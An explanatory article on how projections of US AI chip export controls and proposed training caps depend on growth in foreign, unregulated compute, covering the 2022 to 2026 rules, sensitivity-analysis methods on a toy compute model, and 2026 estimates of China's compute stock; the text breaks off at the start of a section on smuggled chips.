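# How Projections of AI Compute Controls Depend on Foreign Compute Growth

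## Compute controls and the compute they do not reach

Compute is the capacity used to train and run AI models, counted in chips or in arithmetic operations. Compute controls limit who may obtain or rent AI chips, or how much compute a training run may use. Since October 2022, the United States has used such controls to keep advanced chips from China. Some researchers propose another kind, in which several states agree to cap or pause the training of the largest models. Any forecast of what either kind achieves depends on an assumption about the compute it does not reach: chips from Chinese factories, smuggled chips, chips rented in third countries, and undeclared stocks.

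### Why governments can control chips

Developers train large AI models on thousands of specialised chips, which work together as one cluster and use a great deal of power. Running a finished model also takes compute, since many copies serve users at once. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that governments can control compute more effectively than the other two technical inputs to AI, data and algorithms. Data, algorithms and trained models can be copied and shared without the owner losing them, but a chip is a physical object that only one buyer can have at a time. Inspectors can also count chips, and a building full of them is hard to hide.

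Chip supply is also concentrated in a small number of companies, which dominate design, fabrication and the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, so a few governments can affect world supply by regulating them. Sastry and colleagues also list factors that weaken this influence: better algorithms and hardware make capable models easier to build over time, some dangerous narrow models need little compute, and controls give their targets a reason to divert chips, evade the rules or build their own supply chains.

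US regulators compare chips' speed by total processing performance (TPP). The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the formula as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, times the bit length of the numbers. Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of 15,832, which corresponds to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and the newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000. Analysts often convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e), and a B200 counts as about 2.3. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so it counts as exactly one, even though it has more and faster memory.

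### Denying a rival, or limiting everyone who agrees

A state or group of allies that imposes an export control tries to create a gap between itself and a rival by denying the rival chips while its own developers train at full speed.

A cap sets a maximum amount of compute for a training run, and a pause temporarily stops the training of more capable models. Both bind the states that propose them as well as everyone else who signs. Sastry and colleagues describe several ways to enforce such limits, including physically restricting the links between chips so that only a limited number can work together, and hardware that lets a large run start only when several parties approve it. They present these as illustrations and disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.

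Growth in foreign compute shrinks the gap that an export control creates, but the controlling state keeps whatever lead its own training gives it. Under a pause, however, the signatories stop advancing, so an outsider with enough chips can pass them.

### US export controls from 2022 to January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports, issued its first controls on advanced AI chips on 7 October 2022. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised them a year later. The 2022 controls depended partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, and Nvidia had sold versions with slower links to China. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, the bureau replaced link speed with performance density, which is roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. It also extended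 licence requirements to 43 countries to catch shipments that passed through intermediaries, and began requiring a licence for chips sent anywhere "for an entity" headquartered in China.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended export licensing worldwide. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the rule sorted countries into tiers, set chip allocations for some, and added a control on the weights of advanced models (the numbers that make up a trained network). Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. That month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, but it had no replacement ready. The older controls on China stayed in force.

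The Bureau of Industry and Security then loosened the controls. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau, which made some sales of the H200 possible. Under the text in the Federal Register (2026), shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to customers in the United States, and the recipient must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. The number of sales that followed also depended on Beijing.

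### The remote-access rule of November 2026

These rules all dealt mainly with the movement of chips. A Chinese company that could not buy an H100 could still get remote access to one by renting it in someone else's data centre. In a January 2025 conversation on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Malaysia had been adding around three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, about as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He attributed much of that added capacity to ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

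The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Its central provision covers data centres outside the United States that supply compute to companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. An exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to such a data centre if the exporter knows that the centre gives these companies access to more than 12 million TPP in total. By the National Law Review's calculation, 758 H100s, 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip GB200 racks exceed this threshold. The threshold is low compared with the thousands of chips in a frontier training cluster, and it is less than half of the 26.9 million TPP that the AI Diffusion Rule would have let each customer import in a year without a licence.

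Operators cannot avoid the threshold by splitting capacity between sites, because the count covers all "linked data centers" that pool their resources. Exporters cannot easily plead ignorance, because the bureau presumes they knew if the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information about its customers. The duty also applies after delivery. According to a second account in the National Law Review (2026), an operator that starts renting compute above the threshold to a Chinese company needs authorisation for chips it already has. Data centres that were doing so before publication have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. The bureau reviews applications case by case, and it exempts compute that serves only commercial recommendation systems, provided the supplier reports the arrangement.

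A separate provision now requires a licence to export advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for, because the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion there. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt from this requirement if the exporter files monthly reports. The data-centre provision, however, has no exception for American operators, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes.

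The third part of the rule covers foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs. Without it, a Chinese company could design its own AI chip and have it made outside China. The bureau already presumed that an advanced logic chip from a foundry was a controlled data-centre chip unless the foundry or the company that packages the chip could show otherwise. The November rule removes two of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent is in China, in certain other listed countries, or in the five countries above. It also requires a licence, whatever the destination, for such chips from any designer that is neither "approved" nor "authorized". This affects designers in friendly countries too. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that Israeli designers cannot qualify as "authorized" and face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

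Finally, the rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

It is uncertain whether all of this will hold up in law. WilmerHale notes that the bureau used to advise cloud providers that selling computing capacity was not subject to export rules, since the provider ships nothing to the user. The bureau had also backed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it authority over remote access, which has not become law. The rule is interim and open to comment until 19 January 2027. Its effect on Chinese compute will depend on licences and inspections that have barely begun.

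### Unregulated relative to which control?

Unregulated compute is capacity that a given control does not limit in practice, because the law does not cover it or is evaded. Suppose a Chinese company was renting 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP, in a Malaysian data centre on 1 November 2026. That capacity was unregulated at the time. By the end of the month the rules covered it, although the chips had not moved, and the operator had until February to get a licence.

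The words "in practice" matter in that definition because the bureau now maintains that some of this renting was always illegal. Holland & Knight quote its position that the 2023 phrase "for an entity" already covered a data centre where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary remote user, with more than 50 percent of the compute, and its advice that violators should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such assertions contestable, and a court may have to settle the point. The dispute makes little difference to a projection. The companies did rent the chips and train on them, so the capacity counts as compute that the earlier controls failed to limit.

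The table sorts some cases by the control involved. Its last column covers a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to cap training.

| Compute | US rules as enforced before November 2026 | US rules since | A US–Chinese training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s in Malaysia that a Chinese company rents | Outside | Inside | Inside, if the cap follows companies abroad |
| 1,000 H100s in Texas that a Chinese company rents | Outside | Outside | Inside |
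| H100s that smugglers have brought into China | Illegal, but unregulated in practice | The same | Inside only if China declares them or inspectors find them |
| Chips that China designs and makes at home | Outside in practice | Outside in practice | Inside, if China declares them |
| An American company's own cluster in the United States | Outside | Outside | Inside |

The November rule does not by its terms reach the rented compute in the Texas row because a chip in a US data centre has never been exported, according to the National Law Review. US rules are hard to enforce on chips that China makes at home. In May 2025 the bureau warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere risks violating those rules, according to Mondaq, but the US government has little means to stop a Chinese company from using them in China.

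"China's unregulated compute" therefore has no fixed size. A forecast made in the summer of 2026 could reasonably place no limit on the growth of rented capacity, but one made in December has to include assumptions about how many operators will comply, how many will get licences, and how many Chinese customers will move to sites below the threshold or in the United States.

### What the projections measure

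Forecasters estimate the effect of a control by comparing the projected path with the control in place against a baseline, the projected path without it. Published projections express the difference in several ways.

The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's on a given date. The compute delay is how many months later the follower reaches a given level of compute because of the control. The capability lag is how many months later the follower's best models match the performance of the leader's. For a pause, the usual question is how long it can last before someone outside it, or cheating inside it, has enough compute for the training it forbids. The response window is the time a country has to act after a rival secretly breaks an agreement and before the breach becomes decisive.

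A case with invented numbers shows how far these can diverge. The leader has 10 million H100e and the follower 2 million, and both double their stock every year. A control then halves the follower's compute at every date, leaving it with 1 million today. The ratio goes from 5 to 10. Since the follower doubles every year, it reaches each level exactly 12 months late. In general,

delay in months = 12 × ln(size of the cut) ÷ ln(yearly growth factor),

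where a halving counts as a cut of 2. If the follower's compute grew fourfold a year, the same halving would cost it only 6 months.

This estimate of the capability lag rests on two more assumptions: performance depends only on compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, and that efficiency triples every year for both sides. With compute doubling each year, the product grows sixfold a year. A fivefold gap then takes 10.8 months to cross, and a tenfold gap takes 15.4 months.

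| Measure | Baseline | With the control | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute ratio | 5 | 10 | Doubles |
| Compute delay | 0 | 12 months | 12 months |
| Capability lag | 10.8 months | 15.4 months | 4.6 months |

The control doubled the leader's compute advantage but gained the leader less than five months, so a supporter can truthfully cite the first result and an opponent the second.

The same arithmetic applies to a pause. Suppose the leader stops training, the follower stays outside the agreement, and the forbidden run needs 8 million H100e. The follower reaches that level in 24 months if it starts with 2 million, or in 36 months if export controls have held it to 1 million. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for the run to a third of the previous year's level each year, these times fall to about 9 and 14 months.

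## How the sensitivity of a projection is measured

A projection is sensitive to an assumption if plausible changes in that assumption move the result a lot. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli et al., 2019) distinguishes two tasks that modellers often confuse. An uncertainty analysis estimates how widely the result could vary, while a sensitivity analysis works out how much of that variation comes from each input. Of the 280 highly cited papers reviewed after a search for sensitivity analyses, 24 contained only an uncertainty analysis.

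A model with two stocks of compute and two growth rates is enough to show how the main methods work and where each goes wrong.

### A model of two growing stocks

Suppose that all of a follower's compute is unregulated. It starts at U₀ and grows at a continuous rate g, so after t years the follower has U₀e^(gt). The leader starts with L₀ and grows at a rate r. The compute ratio after T years is then

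R(T) = R₀ × e^((r − g)T), where R₀ = L₀ ÷ U₀.

A continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so compute that doubles every year has a rate of ln 2, or about 0.69. If the leader and the follower grow equally fast, the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's stays at its starting value, R₀. If the follower grows faster, the ratio shrinks, and once it drops below 1, the follower has more compute than the leader.

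Now suppose a new control removes a constant share s of the follower's compute at every date. This could happen if the follower always rents the same share of its compute abroad and the control ends the renting. The follower then has (1 − s)U₀e^(gt), and it reaches its old level for time t only after a further delay D:

(1 − s)U₀e^(g(t + D)) = U₀e^(gt).

Cancelling U₀e^(gt) from both sides leaves (1 − s)e^(gD) = 1, and taking logarithms gives

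D = −ln(1 − s) ÷ g.

This is the earlier formula for the compute delay, with the cut written as a share. Both U₀ and t have dropped out, so the delay is the same at every date and does not depend on how much compute the follower has today. It depends only on the share removed and on the follower's growth rate. For a control that removes one third:

| Unregulated compute doubles every | Compute delay | Rise in the compute ratio |
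|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.5 months | 50% |
| 12 months | 7 months | 50% |
| 24 months | 14 months | 50% |

The same cut corresponds to fewer months when foreign compute grows faster. The ratio rises by 50 percent in every row, so a forecaster who reports only that rise doesn't show how much the result in months depends on foreign growth.

The formula holds only if the share stays constant. If the control instead removes a fixed number of chips once, equal to a third of today's stock, the delay shrinks over time because a fixed loss matters less as the stock grows. With a baseline that doubles every year and the rest of the follower's growth unchanged, the follower returns to today's level in 5 months but reaches four times that level only 1.4 months late. If the control slows growth, the delay lengthens over time. When the doubling time rises from 12 to 15 months, the follower reaches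 four times today's level 6 months late and sixteen times today's level 12 months late. Whether a control removes a share, removes a fixed amount or slows growth can therefore matter as much as its initial size.

### Errors in the stock and errors in growth

The logarithm of the compute ratio is a simple sum:

ln R(T) = ln L₀ − ln U₀ + (r − g)T.

If a forecaster knows the leader's figures exactly, and the errors in the follower's starting stock and growth rate are independent, then the variance of this sum is

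var(ln R) = var(ln U₀) + T² var(g).

The first term stays fixed, while the second grows with the square of the time horizon. To show how soon the second overtakes the first, this example assumes that ln U₀ and g are normally distributed, with standard deviations of 0.35 for ln U₀ and 0.25 a year for g. The true stock then has a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of two of the estimate. If the central estimate is that foreign compute doubles every 12 months, growth rates one standard deviation above and below it give doubling times of about 9 and 19 months. These inputs are illustrative and do not estimate any country's compute.

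| Years ahead | Variance from the starting stock | Variance from growth | Share from the starting stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1225 | 0.0625 | 66% |
| 1.4 | 0.1225 | 0.1225 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.1225 | 0.25 | 33% |
| 4 | 0.1225 | 1.0 | 11% |

The crossover comes at 0.35 ÷ 0.25 = 1.4 years. With these inputs, a better count of existing chips would do the most to improve a forecast for next year but would barely improve one for four years ahead. That count is therefore useful for planning a short pause, but judging an export control by its effect in 2030 depends more on knowing how fast foreign supply can grow.

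T is squared because the calculation assumes that the forecaster is wrong about growth by the same amount every year. If the errors were instead independent from one year to the next, the growth term would be T × 0.0625. The starting stock would then explain 33 percent of the variance at four years, and the crossover would come at almost two years. Real errors probably fall between these two cases, since a factory that opens late affects several years but not all of them.

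### Changing one assumption at a time

In a one-at-a-time test, the modeller keeps every input except one at its best estimate, sets that one to a low value and then a high value, and records the results. A tornado chart shows each input's range of results as a horizontal bar, usually with the longest at the top.

Take the earlier example of 10 million H100e against 2 million, with both sides doubling every year, so that the compute ratio stays at 5. The illustrative distributions above then give these bars:

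| Input moved from its 10th to its 90th percentile | Ratio after 1 year | Ratio after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Follower's starting stock: 1.3 to 3.1 million H100e | 7.8 to 3.2 | 7.8 to 3.2 |
| Follower's doubling time: 22 down to 8 months | 6.9 to 3.6 | 18.0 to 1.4 |

A tornado chart is valid only for the date it covers. The starting stock has the longer bar after one year, but growth has by far the longer bar after four.

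The test also misses the effect of combined changes, because it never moves two inputs together. If the starting stock and the growth rate are both at their 90th percentile, the ratio after four years is 0.89 and the follower is ahead. Neither bar for that year extends below 1, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the follower cannot overtake the leader within the ranges tested.

This blind spot grows quickly with the number of inputs. Saltelli and colleagues describe the possible combinations of three inputs as a cube. One-at-a-time tests move from its centre towards its faces and never reach its corners. Every point they test lies within a sphere that touches the faces and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills a quarter of one percent of the space, and the tests do not cover all of that sphere. The argument comes from an earlier paper, *How to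 Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*.

One-at-a-time tests are adequate for a linear model, in which each input adds the same amount regardless of the other inputs' values. In the small model here, they work for ln R at a fixed date but not for R, because the effects on R multiply. Saltelli and colleagues could identify 61 percent of the models in their sample as nonlinear and 7 percent as linear, but 34 percent of the papers relied on one-at-a-time tests.

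### Monte Carlo simulation

To cover combinations of input values, a modeller can give each input a probability distribution, draw a random value for each, run the model, and repeat this thousands of times to get a distribution of results. Some published projections of export controls and pauses use this method.

The small model can be solved exactly, which gives the figures that a long simulation would approach. After four years the median ratio is 5, and 90 percent of the results lie between 0.9 and 29. The follower is ahead in about 6 percent of them. The mean is higher than the median, at 8.8, because a few cases of very slow foreign growth produce very large ratios. After one year the 90 percent range is only 2.5 to 10, and the follower is ahead in fewer than one result in 10,000.

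These figures assume that the two errors are independent. If they are correlated, the variance has a third term:

var(ln R) = var(ln U₀) + T² var(g) + 2T cov(ln U₀, g).

The estimates of today's stock and of growth can be positively or negatively correlated, depending on how the forecaster made them. A forecaster who knows the stock of two years ago and infers growth from the increase since then will overestimate growth whenever they overestimate today's stock. A forecaster who knows how many chips foreign factories will be able to make in 2030 and works back from that will underestimate growth whenever they overestimate today's stock. In a simulation that draws each input separately, and so assumes no correlation, the follower has a 6 percent chance of being ahead after four years. That chance rises to 9 percent with a correlation of +0.5 and falls to 3 percent with a correlation of −0.5.

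Ranges that are too narrow do more damage. If the forecaster halves the standard deviation of g to 0.125, the chance that the follower gets ahead within four years falls from 6 percent to 0.4 percent. Nothing in the output would reveal the mistake, and the narrower distribution would seem to reflect better knowledge.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest that this is sometimes deliberate. A simulation with honest inputs can produce a range too wide to support any recommendation, and modellers may then "massage" the inputs until the result looks more useful. They also say that in disputes over regulation, the regulated side tends to exaggerate uncertainty and regulators tend to understate it. In a dispute over chip controls, an opponent could widen the range for foreign growth until the delay looked unknowable, and a supporter could narrow it until the delay looked certain. Saltelli and colleagues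 recommend auditing the source of each range as well as the model's calculations.

### Dividing the variance between inputs

A simulation shows how widely the results vary but does not by itself show which input is responsible. Variance-based indices measure how much each input contributes to that variation. They originate with Sobol' (1990), who proved in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models* that a function can be split into parts that depend on single inputs, on pairs of inputs, and so on. He also proposed a Monte Carlo algorithm for measuring the contribution of any group of inputs.

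The first-order index of an input X, for a result Y, is

S = V(E(Y | X)) ÷ V(Y).

To calculate the first-order sensitivity index of an input X, the modeller fixes X at one value and averages the result over all the other inputs, then repeats this for many values of X. The index is the variance of those averages as a share of the total variance. If the inputs are independent, it is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if the true value of X were known.

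The total index adds every interaction in which X takes part:

S(total) = E(V(Y | all inputs except X)) ÷ V(Y).

This is the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone fixed everything except X.

For ln R after four years, the first-order indices are simply the variance split above, 11 percent for the starting stock and 89 percent for growth, and there is no interaction. The ratio R gives different numbers:

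| Source of variance in R after 4 years | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Starting stock | 6% | 17% |
| Growth rate | 83% | 94% |
| The two together (interaction) | 11% | – |

The starting stock has more influence through its interaction with growth than on its own, since an error in today's count matters more when the ratio is large. The total indices add up to more than 100 percent because both include the interaction.

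Sobol′ (2001), in *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*, warns against ranking inputs by first-order indices alone when these add up to much less than 1. In his example, two of the inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements, each of which may have little effect alone even though compounds containing both have a large effect. He also proves that if a modeller fixes an input at any single value, the mean squared error is at least the input's total index times the output's variance. Treating the follower's starting stock as known would therefore produce a mean squared error of at least 17 percent of the variance in the four-year ratio, although the stock's first-order index is only 6 percent.

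The standard design for this calculation needs N(p + 2) model runs for p inputs, where N is the size of the random sample, according to *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026). Ten inputs and a sample of 1,000 require 12,000 runs, which take almost no time on a one-line model but can take weeks on a slow simulation.

The relation between first-order and total indices holds only for independent inputs, according to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022). If a high starting stock usually goes with high growth, a forecaster who learns the stock also learns something about growth, and there is no single correct way to divide the projection's variance between the two.

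Dividing up the variance can also be the wrong approach. The compute delay has g in the denominator, so draws of g close to zero give delays of centuries. With the normal distribution used above, the variance of the delay is infinite, so the indices do not exist, because Sobol′ assumes a function whose square has a finite integral. A forecaster can avoid this by putting the distribution on the doubling time instead, because the delay is proportional to it, or by reporting percentiles of the delay.

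### Break-even analysis

A forecaster can also work backwards from a conclusion to the value of an input at which it would change. Setting R(T) to 1 and solving for the follower's growth rate gives

g* = r + ln(R₀) ÷ T.

If the leader has five times the follower's compute today and doubles its stock every year, the follower must sustain a growth rate of at least g* ≈ 1.10, or a doubling about every 7.6 months, to overtake it within four years. An error in the starting stock alone would have to be fivefold to have the same effect. The first question in judging whether the lead is safe is therefore whether foreign compute could double every seven or eight months for four years.

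The same method works for the delay. Suppose a government considers a control worthwhile only if it delays the follower by at least 12 months. The control must then remove a share of compute equal to 1 − e^(−g), which is 75 percent if unregulated compute doubles every 6 months, 50 percent if it doubles every 12 months, and 29 percent if it doubles every 24 months.

Break-even analysis uses no probabilities, so it cannot show how likely the follower is to cross the threshold. The threshold also depends on the other inputs. If the follower starts with 3 million H100e instead of 2 million, a doubling every 8.4 months is enough for it to catch up in four years. A published break-even value is therefore nearly meaningless without the other inputs.

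### Scenario discovery

With many inputs, the boundary between success and failure is too complicated to work out by hand. Scenario discovery uses a computer to find and describe it. The technique is part of robust decision making, a set of methods from the US research institute RAND. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, by Lempert, Popper and Bankes, proposes that planners ask which actions today will serve their interests across a vast range of plausible futures, rather than what the long-term future will bring.

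Analysts start with a policy and a goal, run a model with many combinations of inputs, and mark the runs in which the policy misses the goal. Algorithms then search for simple conditions that most of these failures share. *Scenarios that illuminate vulnerabilities and robust responses* (Lempert, 2012) defines a scenario as a concise summary of the future conditions in which a proposed policy would fail. *A New Analytic Method for Finding Policy-Relevant Scenarios* (Groves and Lempert, 2007) applies the approach to water management in California.

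On the compute model, let the policy be a control that removes a share s of unregulated compute, and let the goal be a delay of at least 12 months. Analysts do not know s, because it depends on evasion, so they spread their runs evenly over shares from 10 to 60 percent and doubling times from 6 to 24 months. The control fails in 69 percent of these combinations. Two simple descriptions of the failures are:

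| Description | Runs inside it that fail | Failures that it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time under 18 months and share removed under 37% | 100% | 52% |
| Doubling time under 18 months and share removed under 50% | 91% | 71% |

The first never gives a false alarm but misses almost half of the failures, while the second catches more of them but gives some false alarms. No pair of simple limits fits the true boundary exactly, because the boundary is a curve. Two behavioural experiments in *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) found that users of such scenarios preferred greater accuracy.

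Unlike a tornado chart, scenario discovery finds interactions, since each description here combines fast growth with weak enforcement. Analysts can also use the descriptions to decide what to change. In the version in *A General, Analytic Method for Generating Robust Strategies and Narrative Scenarios*, they next look for strategies that hedge against the failures and compare what the hedges cost. For this control, a hedge might be a second measure that slows the growth of foreign chip production, so that the delay no longer depends only on how much renting the control stops.

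The figure of 69 percent is a share of runs, not a probability. If the analysts had tested doubling times up to 36 months, fewer runs would have failed, even though real-world conditions would have been the same. If they had tested only doubling times between 18 and 24 months, they would have missed the worst failures. Scenario discovery is as vulnerable to narrow input ranges as the other methods are. Correlated inputs can also distort its results, because some of the combinations it counts may be nearly impossible.

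All of these methods are also limited to testing the assumptions that the modeller chose to vary, as Saltelli and colleagues point out. Every run here assumed that the control removes a constant share. If it instead removes a fixed number of chips, or prompts the follower to build factories it would not otherwise have built, the equation is wrong, and sampling more values of s and g will not reveal the error.

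### Scenarios with and without probabilities

Forecasters disagree about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. Lempert reviews this debate in climate research. People who favour probabilities argue that decision makers cannot choose between options without knowing how likely each future is, and that experts are best placed to tell them. If experts don't provide probabilities, users make up their own. The emissions scenarios that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published in 2000 had no probabilities, and many users counted the scenarios or treated everything within the range as equally likely. Probabilities can also correct for vivid stories, which make an unfamiliar future seem more likely than it is.

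Opponents answer that in a dispute people will attack the probabilities, which lets them dismiss the whole analysis or focus on too few futures. Decision makers who accept the probabilities may forget how weak the evidence for them was and adopt a policy that is needlessly vulnerable to surprise.

Lempert attributes much of the disagreement to people using scenarios for two different tasks. Probabilities help when people choose from a fixed set of options, because they need to weigh the outcomes. When people are still working out what the problem is and which options exist, probabilities can lead them to rule out possible futures too early. He notes that private companies often keep to the second task, but that governments find this harder.

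For compute controls, how useful a probability distribution is depends on the input as well as the task. The starting stock of compute already exists, and shipment records, satellite images and company accounts can narrow down its size, so a distribution for it can represent real evidence. The growth rate over four years depends partly on what foreign governments decide, including how they respond to the control, and no record of similar cases shows how often they choose one response over another. A distribution for growth may therefore express little more than the forecaster's opinion, and readers with different opinions have no reason to accept the result.

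A projection can use both. The next table keeps the illustrative distribution for the starting stock but treats growth as three scenarios with no probabilities. The leader's figures and the central estimate of the follower's stock are unchanged.

| Follower's compute doubles every | Median ratio after 4 years | 90% range | Chance that the follower is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 20 | 11 to 36 | Practically none |
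| 12 months | 5 | 2.8 to 8.9 | Practically none |
| 8 months | 1.25 | 0.7 to 2.2 | 26% |

The full simulation put the chance that the follower gets ahead at about 6 percent. The table shows that almost all of this risk comes from fast foreign growth, so a reader who considers an 8-month doubling time impossible can ignore that part of the risk. Treating the three rows as equally likely gives 9 percent, but no evidence supports that figure.

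A government that has to decide this month whether to spend a fixed budget on inspectors or on satellite monitoring has to put some weight on each row of such a table, and it should say where the weights came from. A government that is still designing a control, or negotiating one with a rival whose forecasts differ from its own, benefits more from leaving the rows unweighted, because the two sides can then agree on what would happen in each case without first agreeing on which case will occur.

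## Estimates of the compute China can use now

No public record shows how many AI chips Chinese companies can use. Chip makers' accounts cover legal sales fairly well, but smugglers publish no sales figures and cloud providers don't reveal how much compute they rent to Chinese customers. Analysts therefore estimate the total from partial evidence. In 2026 their central estimates were 2.8 million and 4.6 million H100e, and one set of published shares implies about 6 million. Some of the difference is due to growth during the year, and much of the rest to which chips analysts chose to include.

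### Two counts from April 2026

ChinaTalk published two estimates of the compute China can use on consecutive days. In the first, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria adds up the supply from four sources.

| Source | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
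| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about the legal imports. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for China, so nearly all sales of those models went there. It sold the older A100 worldwide, and he has to guess China's share. He relies on company reports and data from the research group Epoch AI for domestic chips. Huawei accounts for 77 percent of the domestic total, with about 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 Ascend 910C chips, which he counts as roughly 0.34 and 0.77 H100e each. He estimated rented compute with a Monte Carlo simulation that used a range for each known cluster and a multiplier for undiscovered ones. The largest unknown was a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in Johor, Malaysia.

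The range for the total is probably too wide for 90 percent confidence. Its ends are almost exactly the sums of the four lower ends and the four upper ends, which is correct only if all four estimates err in the same direction. If the errors are independent, a rough calculation gives about 2.2 to 4.0 million. Errors in the smuggled and rented figures may offset each other, because a chip that went to a Malaysian data centre and can no longer be traced is either in China or still in Malaysia, possibly serving Chinese customers. Zakaria claims confidence only to within an order of magnitude. His published range corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.30 in the logarithm of the stock, close to the 0.35 in the earlier illustration.

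Nick Corvino's count, which ChinaTalk published the next day, starts from workloads. He estimates that China's chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses of finished models need 237,000 H100e running continuously. He assumes that working chips are busy 55 percent of the time, which raises the requirement to 431,000. Training adds 128,000. Finally he assumes that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are operating at any moment:

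(237,000 ÷ 0.55 + 128,000) ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino extrapolates the training figure from one disclosed run. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million H800-hours for its V3 model, and Corvino adds 50 percent for likely underreporting. He then scales up to five large labs, ten mid-sized labs and five state or military-adjacent organisations, which gives about 298 million H100e-hours a year. If training clusters run for four months a year at 80 percent utilisation, each chip supplies 2,336 hours a year, so the total requires about 128,000 H100e.

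Corvino took the 20 percent from conversations and commonly proposed figures, and the total depends heavily on it. At 10 percent the total is 5.6 million, and at 30 percent it is 1.9 million. He also seems to misapply the percentage by dividing a figure that already includes idle chips, which counts some of the idleness twice. He defines the percentage as the share of all purchased chips that are in use at a given moment, so he should divide only the running compute by it. That compute is 237,000 H100e for using models plus a yearly average of 34,000 for training, which would give a total of about 1.4 million.

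The two analysts compared results only after finishing, and Corvino warns that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Their agreement is only weak evidence for either number. If he had chosen 15 or 25 percent, both well inside his range, he would have reported 3.7 million or 2.2 million, respectively.

### The October estimate of 4.6 million

In October 2026 the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated the compute available to China at 4.6 million H100e and projected 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. The total covers the same four sources as Zakaria's. According to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, the institute estimates that nearly a quarter of the compute is rented and a further fifth is smuggled. The table's figures for the institute's last two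 components are calculated from those shares.

| Millions of H100e | ChinaTalk, April | IFP, October |
|---|---|---|
| Rented | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Smuggled | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | 1.4 | 2.7 |
| Total | 2.8 | 4.6 |

Zakaria's data mostly run to the end of 2025. The two totals, nine months apart, imply that China's compute doubles about every 13 months only if they are comparable measurements, and new chips can hardly explain all of the increase between them. Legal imports and Chinese chips together rose by 1.3 million H100e between the two counts. David Feith, in an analysis on the Hudson Institute's site, cites an earlier IFP estimate that Huawei would make the equivalent of only 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in all of 2026. That is roughly 0.14 to 0.37 million H100e, since a B300 has about the same 8-bit speed as a B200. If Huawei still makes about three quarters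 of China's domestic compute, all Chinese companies together would add at most half a million H100e that year.

Legal imports are an unlikely source for the other 0.8 million. Hindustan Times reports that Beijing has in effect blocked the H200 sales that Washington now allows, and that a large number of H200s are said to be in Hong Kong. Counting those chips before they enter the mainland gives a higher total. The most likely explanation is that the institute also counts more of the chips that already existed in April. In that case, the true growth rate is lower than the rate calculated from the two totals.

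The number of tokens (word fragments) that AI models process worldwide has risen about fivefold a year. If China's use of models grew that fast in 2026, it would need 11 million H100e by December under Corvino's formula, more than twice the institute's October figure. Either Chinese demand grew more slowly or companies got far more work out of each chip, so usage statistics are a poor guide to how fast the stock of compute is growing.

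### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates the amount separately from chips that disappear from legitimate supply chains and from chips on sale in China.

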